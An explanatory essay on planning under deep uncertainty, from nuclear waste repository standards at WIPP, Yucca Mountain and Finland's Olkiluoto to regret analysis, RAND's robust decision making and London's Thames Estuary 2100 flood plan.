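The rule does not account for how much drilling can change. In 1900 it would have given a rate near zero, because hardly anyone had drilled that deep in the basin. When DOE first applied, drillers there seldom used horizontal wells. DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) cites an estimate that 95% of rigs in the wider Permian Basin now drill them. Companies completed 1,174 wells in the Delaware Basin in the year to August 2023. The basin covers about 23,000 square kilometres, so one year at that pace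 adds about five boreholes per square kilometre to the 10,000-year rate, more than a tenth of the 1996 figure.

If that pace continued for 10,000 years, there would be about 500 boreholes per square kilometre. It almost certainly won't continue that long, and the Boston and Washington B teams both expected oil and gas drilling to end within 500 years. The official rate is therefore probably too low for the next few decades and far too high for most of the time after that. DOE updates it every five years while WIPP is open, but nobody can count on updates after the site closes.

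The 10,000-year calculation also leaves out accidents before closure. In February 2014 a drum of waste ruptured underground and shut the plant for about three years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP shipment rates gradually rebounding, GAO finds*. Workers at another laboratory had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste.

### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The United States planned to bury spent fuel from its nuclear power stations at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2001 the EPA required that, for 10,000 years, the repository expose anyone living nearby to no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

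Congress had told EPA to base the standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years. The largest doses might come several hundred thousand years from now, after the containers have failed. The Academy thought experts could assess the site for as long as its geology stayed stable, which it put at about a million years. Nevada and an environmental group sued, and in July 2004 a federal court threw out the 10,000-year cut-off. The court did not rule on whether 15 millirem was low enough.

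EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) explains that the agency responded in 2005 by proposing to keep the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and allow 350 millirem from then until a million years. The higher figure was the difference in natural radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, a town near the site, so people in the valley would receive no more radiation in total than people in Colorado already do. The final rule lowered the later limit to 100 millirem. It also applied both limits to the mean of the projected doses, although EPA had proposed using the median for the later period. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* calls the standard the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health so far ahead.

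EPA's main reason for a looser limit after 10,000 years was that the projections become more uncertain. This is partly reasonable, because uncertainty alone can raise the mean projected dose. Suppose two sites each have a median projected dose of 5 millirem, and uncertainty about the natural logarithm of the dose follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 at the first site and 2 at the second, the mean doses are 8 and 37 millirem. The second site would fail a 15-millirem limit only because its dose is more uncertain, and a strict enough limit would rule out every site for the same reason.

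But our knowing less about people in the year 20,000 does not make them less vulnerable to radiation. The looser limit allows a larger risk to them so that a site can pass the test. That may be reasonable if the alternatives are worse, but to know whether they are, EPA would have to compare the repository with leaving the waste on the surface, where people must guard it.

The million-year standard also assumes very little social change. DOE must calculate the dose to an imaginary person who lives as people in Amargosa Valley do today. The government abandoned the project in 2010, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided whether to license it, so no repository has yet had to pass this test.

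### From radioactive decay to language

Radioactive decay is the most predictable part of a safety case. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,110 years, which physicists know to within about 30 years. After 10,000 years, 75% of it will be left, and the uncertainty in the half-life changes that amount by less than 0.04%. After a million years, less than a trillionth will be left, and the uncertainty in that amount is still only about 4%. Errors in a decay rate compound like errors in economic growth, but this rate is known very precisely, and nothing that happens to the repository will change it much.

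Rock is also fairly predictable. The salt at WIPP is about 250 million years old, and little water can have flowed through it in that time, or the salt would have dissolved. The rock at Yucca Mountain formed more than 10 million years ago, so a million years is a small addition to its history. It is harder to predict how water will move through cracks in the rock and how fast metal containers will corrode. EPA considers the failure of the engineered barriers, especially the containers, the overriding uncertainty in projecting Yucca Mountain's performance.

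Nobody can predict in which century the climate will turn wetter, but a safety assessment often doesn't need the date. For Yucca Mountain, EPA lets DOE represent the climate after the first 10,000 years as constant, with more water flowing through the repository. DOE can then assume a long-run effect instead of forecasting how the climate will change, which should be adequate as long as the assumed flow is high enough.

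Institutions are much less predictable than rocks. Few states have lasted even a thousand years, and EPA lets WIPP count on guards for only a hundred years. Its rules require a site to be safe even if every government that knows about it disappears, so planners need to predict less about governments than about rocks.

Language may be harder still. Most English speakers can't read the English of a thousand years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86% of its most basic words per thousand years. At that rate, 22% would survive for 10,000 years. Linguists have since found that the rate varies too much between languages for this figure to be more than a rough guide.

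### Whether to leave a warning

EPA requires DOE to mark the site as permanently as practicable and to put records in archives around the world. After the futures panel, Sandia asked two more teams to design the markers. One suggested filling the site with enormous concrete thorns to frighten people who couldn't read the warnings. DOE's plan is plainer, with granite monuments inscribed in seven languages and a large bank of earth.

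Two of the four futures teams suggested considering no markers, because a marker might attract people. Someone who doesn't fully understand the warning may learn only that ancient people buried something there, and want to dig it up. The Washington A team discussed putting a museum above the site to preserve knowledge of it, which would help only as long as people kept the museum open.

This worry seems reasonable given the panel's numbers. If markers halved the chance of accidental drilling into the waste but doubled the chance that archaeologists reach it, the Boston team's figures imply that the drilling risk would fall by 1.9 percentage points and the archaeological risk would rise by 3.2. On Washington B's figures, the drilling risk would fall by 0.5 points and the archaeological risk would rise by 3. On Washington A's, halving the risk from resource extraction would lower it by 10 points,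 and markers would probably be worthwhile.

Boston and Washington B also expected the drilling in the first few centuries and nearly all the archaeology later, so a marker that people could read for 500 years and that then vanished might be better than a permanent one. EPA's rules partly reflect how quickly warnings could lose their meaning. They let DOE assume that markers and records reduce drilling for at most several hundred years, but never that they prevent it entirely. DOE asked to count such a reduction in its first application, and EPA refused.

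### Finland's repository in 2026

On 22 October 2026 Finland's government granted the company Posiva a licence to operate a spent-fuel repository on the island of Olkiluoto, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). It is the first such licence anywhere. Posiva will seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

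The site has one large advantage over WIPP. It is in ordinary rock with no known oil, gas or valuable ore, so people have less reason to drill there, even if they forget the repository exists. Posiva must also store the essential records so that the state can use them after the repository closes.

The repository is not yet operating. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva still has to finish its tests and pass an inspection by the nuclear regulator, and has given no starting date. Posiva must also send the regulator an updated long-term safety case within ten years. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters.

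Posiva's chief executive named the stability of Finnish society as one of the conditions that made the licence possible. The repository's safety is supposed to depend on metal, clay and rock after it closes, but until then it depends on people. Posiva expects to keep placing canisters until the 2120s.

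## Planning methods that rely less on forecasts

Planners can revise most long-range plans after ten or twenty years, so they don't need to know what the world will be like in 2100. They need a first step that turns out tolerably well in most possible futures, and a way of telling when to take the next one. Nuclear waste repositories are an exception. Engineers have to design them to work without human help, because nobody can be sure that people will still be looking after them in a thousand years.

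A *robust plan* does acceptably well across many different futures, though it may not be the best plan for any of them. An *adaptive plan* has several stages and specifies which observable events should trigger a change. A plan can be one without being the other. A sea wall high enough for any plausible flood is robust but not adaptive. A plan to raise the wall after the first flood is adaptive, but that flood could be disastrous.

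### Regret

Suppose a coastal town has to choose its flood defences without knowing how much protection it will need over the next century. It can build a small defence, a large one, or one built in stages, adding to it if the sea rises fast. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage. The *regret*, in brackets, is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the same future.

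| | Low need | Middle need | High need | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small defence | 4 (0) | 14 (4) | 40 (24) | 24 |
| Large defence | 10 (6) | 10 (0) | 16 (0) | 6 |
| Staged defence | 5 (1) | 12 (2) | 17 (1) | 2 |

Staging is never the cheapest plan, but it is always within 2 million of the cheapest, so it has the smallest largest regret.

A planner who prepares for the worst case compares only the highest cost of each plan (40, 16 and 17 million) and picks the large defence, at 16 million. This saves 1 million if need is high but wastes 5 million if it is low.

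A planner who maximises expected value has to start with probabilities. If she gives low, middle and high need chances of 90%, 9% and 1%, the small defence has the lowest average cost, at 5.3 million. If she gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, the large defence has the lowest, at 12.4 million. Her choice is only as reliable as those probabilities, which for a century ahead are often little more than guesses.

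The case for staging depends on the warning coming in time. If the town learned too late that the sea was rising fast, and staging cost 35 million in the high-need future instead of 17 million, its regret there would be 19 million. The large defence would then be the better choice. If q is the chance that the warning comes too late, the average regret of staging in that future is 1 + 18q million, which is below the large defence's 6 million as long as q is under 28%.

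The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, and recognised that the rule has faults. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists several. The rule can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster, and members of a group using it can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each future. The ranking can also change when someone adds a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer offers the town a design that costs 4 million if need is middling, but 30 million if it is low and 60 million if it is high. The lowest cost for middling need is now 4 million, so in that case the regret of staging rises to 8 million and the regret of the large defence rises to 6 million. The large defence now ranks first, although neither plan's costs have changed.

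For these reasons, Lempert and colleagues don't apply the rule mechanically. They look for a plan with small regret in nearly every future, then describe the futures in which it does badly and let people decide whether to accept the risk. They also suggest sometimes dividing regret by the best attainable result, because a $100 shortfall matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

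Robust plans suit those with a lot to lose, including most governments planning for a century. They don't suit an entrepreneur who will risk almost anything for a fortune, because that person cares mainly about the few futures in which a fortune is possible.

### Trying to break a plan

Lempert and colleagues worked at RAND, an American research institute, and call their method robust decision making. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, how likely different outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. The method has roughly six steps:

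1. List some candidate plans, and write a program that can simulate many different futures.
2. Run the plans in hundreds to millions of futures and calculate their regret, using the values of each group with a stake in the decision.
3. Pick a plan whose regret is small in most of them.
4. Have the computer search for futures in which that plan does badly.
5. Revise the plan to cope with those futures, and search again.
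6. If a few futures still break the plan, work out how likely they would have to be for another plan to be better.

This method uses probabilities only at the last step, when only a few still matter. In the town's case, staging has a lower average cost than the small defence if the chance of high need is above 4.2%, and a lower average cost than the large defence if the chance of low need is above 29%. Two councillors who disagree strongly about what the sea will do can therefore both vote for staging, provided each gives high need at least a 5% chance and low need at least a 30% chance.

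In assumption-based planning, an older RAND method, planners take an existing plan and look for assumptions that could make it fail if they turned out to be wrong. They then add actions to make the future they want more likely, actions to limit the damage if an assumption fails, and "signposts", which are observations that would warn them to change the plan. The method needs no simulation, so a small organisation could use it.

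### A hundred-year example

To demonstrate their method, Lempert and colleagues asked how hard governments should push in the near term to cut pollution per dollar of output, given what might happen over the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which tracks income, population and the environment in two regions, the rich OECD countries and the rest of the world.

In the model, economic growth raises pollution, and innovation lowers the pollution per dollar of output. If pollution passes a threshold, the environment can support fewer people. Nobody knows where the threshold is until the world has crossed it. Governments choose a policy at the start, and a later generation chooses the policy that suits it best once damage appears. The model has 43 uncertain inputs, which the team limited to values that reproduce past trends and a range of published forecasts.

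The team scored the results on four measures, which differ in whether they count poorer countries and how much weight they give to the environment. On one measure, the actual twentieth century scored 2.1% overall, while the 1930s and 1940s scored under 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore comparable to the difference between the twentieth century as a whole and a hundred years of depression and world war.

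The first plans sped up innovation by a fixed amount. A slight speed-up looked promising at first, but it did badly in many futures on measures that included the environment or poorer countries. The team tried other amounts, including a crash effort, and found none that was acceptable in every future.

They then tried milestones, where governments set an environmental target and adjust their policies to reach it. These plans were more robust than any fixed one, but in a wider search they found futures where these plans failed too. Under the last plan, Safety Valve, governments set targets ten years ahead and adjust policy every year, but there is a limit on how much they have to spend. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe the same idea for climate policy as a way to make sure that emissions fall without the cuts costing too much.

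Safety Valve did well in nearly all futures on all four measures. The team calculated how likely the few futures in which it failed would have to be for another plan to be the better choice. The team also asked a group of RAND colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the plan against those.

The simulation may favor the adaptive plans, because its governments adjust their policies every year and keep pursuing the target, whereas real governments often react late or drop targets after an election. The model also leaves out education and scientific research, so it can't compare spending on them with pollution policy. Lempert and colleagues say the exercise is a demonstration and that nobody should base policy on it. It does show that a computer can find weaknesses in a plan that its designers missed, because three rounds of plans looked good until the search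 found cases where they failed.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used an adaptive flood plan since 2012. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, runs it with local councils and landowners. The defences consist of 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and over 400 smaller structures. One of the major barriers is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that the agency closes when a storm or unusually high tide threatens the city. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

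The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out what has to happen and by when.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm; choose what to do about the barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the new or upgraded barrier working; raise downstream walls by another 100–150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm |
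| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks for ships |

If new projections show the sea rising faster, the agency builds the same walls sooner. The plan can keep the wall heights fixed because engineers can calculate well how high a wall must be for a given sea level. It leaves the dates adjustable because nobody can predict well when the sea will reach that level.

The agency has seven options for the barrier. It could upgrade the existing one, with or without areas of marsh that store flood water. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at either of two sites and with one set of gates or two. Or it could add a second set of gates to the existing barrier. Four of the options have very similar costs and benefits. The agency can't justify a second set of gates on current projections, but expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks.

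Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency checks sea level, population, wildlife habitat, the condition of the defences and other signs of change every five years, and updates the whole plan every ten. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update moved the deadline for raising upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040. The agency also put all the options back under consideration, because the advantage of the original plan's two favourites had shrunk so much.

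The reviews were working as intended, but in August 2026 it began to look as if their warning might have come too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The barrier is closing more often than its designers expected, which wears it out and leaves less time for maintenance. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. Earlier public estimates put the cost at £6–9 billion (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*).

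If construction takes 30 years, work on a barrier needed by 2050–2060 has to start between 2020 and 2030. An option chosen in 2040 would be ready in 2070, ten to twenty years late. The Environment Agency has said publicly that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. Its published plan still gives 2040 for the decision and 2070 for delivery, though the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page on 6 August.

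A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a barrier stops giving enough protection after another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise, and the sea could rise by up to a centimetre a year. If a replacement takes 30 years to build, work must start by the time the sea has risen 10 centimetres. If it takes 15 years, work can wait until the rise reaches 25 centimetres. An adaptive plan therefore still needs an upper limit on sea-level rise over the time it takes to build, but it doesn't need a forecast to 2100.

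The plan also depends on landowners the Environment Agency doesn't control. Higher upstream walls would let the agency leave the barrier open on more tides, so the barrier would wear out more slowly. But the agency owns only 12% of the estuary's defences, and Rosanes reports that some people inside it doubt enough landowners will cooperate.

### Keeping options open

The agency can choose between sites for a new barrier only if both sites are still free. It has marked out 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and it will need rights to the land for every option until it picks one. Demand for land along the Thames is very high, so this could be expensive.

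An option is worth keeping if

chance of needing it × chance that people then use it well × saving > cost of keeping it

Suppose reserving a site costs £50 million and would save £2 billion if the city needed the site and a later government used it well. The reservation is worth its cost if the chance of both is more than 2.5%. If there is only an even chance that a later government would use the site well, the chance of needing it has to exceed 5%. A planner can often say whether a chance is above or below 5% even when she can't give a precise figure.

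Keeping options open works badly when an irreversible change comes without warning. In the Wonderland model, the first sign of having crossed the threshold is the damage. A government that waits for damage before acting can only adapt to it. To prevent it, the government has to find an earlier sign, such as pollution itself, or pay for protection that may turn out to be unnecessary.

Waiting also costs money. If the town's temporary defences let through floods that cost an extra £0.6 million a year, nine years of waiting costs £5.4 million. When need is low, that is more than the town saves by building in stages instead of building the large defence. Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Adding twenty years of data to a 118-year economic record reduces the error in estimating the average growth rate by only about 8%, assuming that the average never changes and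 yearly shocks are independent. A flood planner can learn much more from twenty years of measurements if the sea starts rising faster.

Later decision-makers may misuse the options left to them. A council can sell land that an earlier one reserved, and a government that finds a pollution target inconvenient can declare that costs have reached the limit in its safety valve. Stricter rules could prevent such misuse, but they would also stop governments from changing course for good reasons. Similarly, leaving a nuclear waste repository open would let later generations retrieve the waste for good reasons or bad ones.

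Planners can also build the capacity to recover, which doesn't require knowing what will go wrong. A food reserve helps after a war, a drought or a volcanic eruption. The Environment Agency accepts that floods will become more frequent in the marshes of the outer Thames estuary, where better walls would protect few properties. It wants communities there to prepare emergency plans and make buildings easier to repair or harder to damage. In the 2026 simulation in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, the share of its resources that a society regains after a collapse was one of the two most influential values, though the modellers had to invent it.

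Recovery takes time and needs survivors. A town that takes ten years to rebuild can cope with a great flood every century but not every decade. Its reserves must also be somewhere the flood can't reach. No recovery plan works after human extinction, so planning for risks of that kind must rely entirely on prevention.

### Whether choosing the futures is a forecast in disguise

Critics can fairly say that this method still relies on forecasts, because someone has to choose which futures to test a plan against. Suppose the town adds a fourth future, with extreme need, in which the small defence costs 100 million, the large one 50 million and staging 70 million. Staging now has a regret of 20 million, and the large defence is again the preferred choice. By leaving that future out, the town in effect judged it too unlikely to matter.

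Lempert and colleagues accept that too narrow a set of futures is the main weakness of their method, so they include doubtful futures at first. If one affects the decision, people can examine it closely and remove it if it is impossible, but they can't examine a future that nobody included. They cite 74 commentators whom the American Press Association asked in 1893 to describe life in the 1990s. Some of the guesses were good, but nobody at the time could have known which. One commentator expected businesses to communicate by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day.

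They also point out that judging whether something is possible requires less knowledge than judging how likely it is. When a probability does matter, a rough one may be enough. If the town's other three futures are equally likely, the large defence has a lower average cost than staging when the chance of extreme need is above about 3%. The town still has to judge whether the chance is above that level, but it can ask engineers and oceanographers for help without needing the whole distribution from them.

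This reply works well for a flood defence, where people understand the main dangers and mostly disagree about their size. It is more limited over a thousand years, because a computer can search only the futures that its program can produce, and a medieval planner with the same software would not have included an industrial revolution. Including every doubtful future also causes a problem under Savage's rule, since one absurd disaster could then determine the whole plan. It is better to use extreme futures to find a plan's weaknesses, and to decide separately how much to pay to fix each one.

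### A test for any plan

A planner can check how much a plan relies on forecasts by listing its assumptions and estimating how long each one will give a better answer than a simple baseline. She should then commit only for as long as every assumption the plan depends on is expected to beat that baseline.

A planner can calculate how long some assumptions can be relied on, for example from the likely error in a growth rate or the half-life of a country's present regime. For others, the best guide is how long earlier versions lasted. The table applies the test to the Thames plan, with rough estimates.

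| Assumption | How long it stays informative |
|---|---|
| The Moon and Sun will keep driving the tides | Far longer than any barrier will last |
| A wall of a given height keeps out a given water level | As long as someone maintains the wall |
| The sea will rise within the projected range | A few decades |
| The deadlines and cost estimates are about right | About ten years, judging by past revisions |
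| Landowners will raise their walls on time | A few years, unless they sign binding agreements |

A project that takes 30 years to build can still pass the test if it doesn't depend on the short-lived assumption, and a planner can often remove that dependence. Land at both sites is useful whichever one the agency picks. A new barrier with room for a second set of gates could work whether the sea rises slowly or fast, so the agency could start building it without knowing which. American regulators similarly refused to let a waste repository rely on guards for more than a century.

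Waiting until 2040 to choose a new barrier depends on the existing one lasting until 2070, so it may be less cautious than it looks. The agency repeated the 2070 date in its 2023 plan, but three years later its officials told ministers that the date might be wrong.
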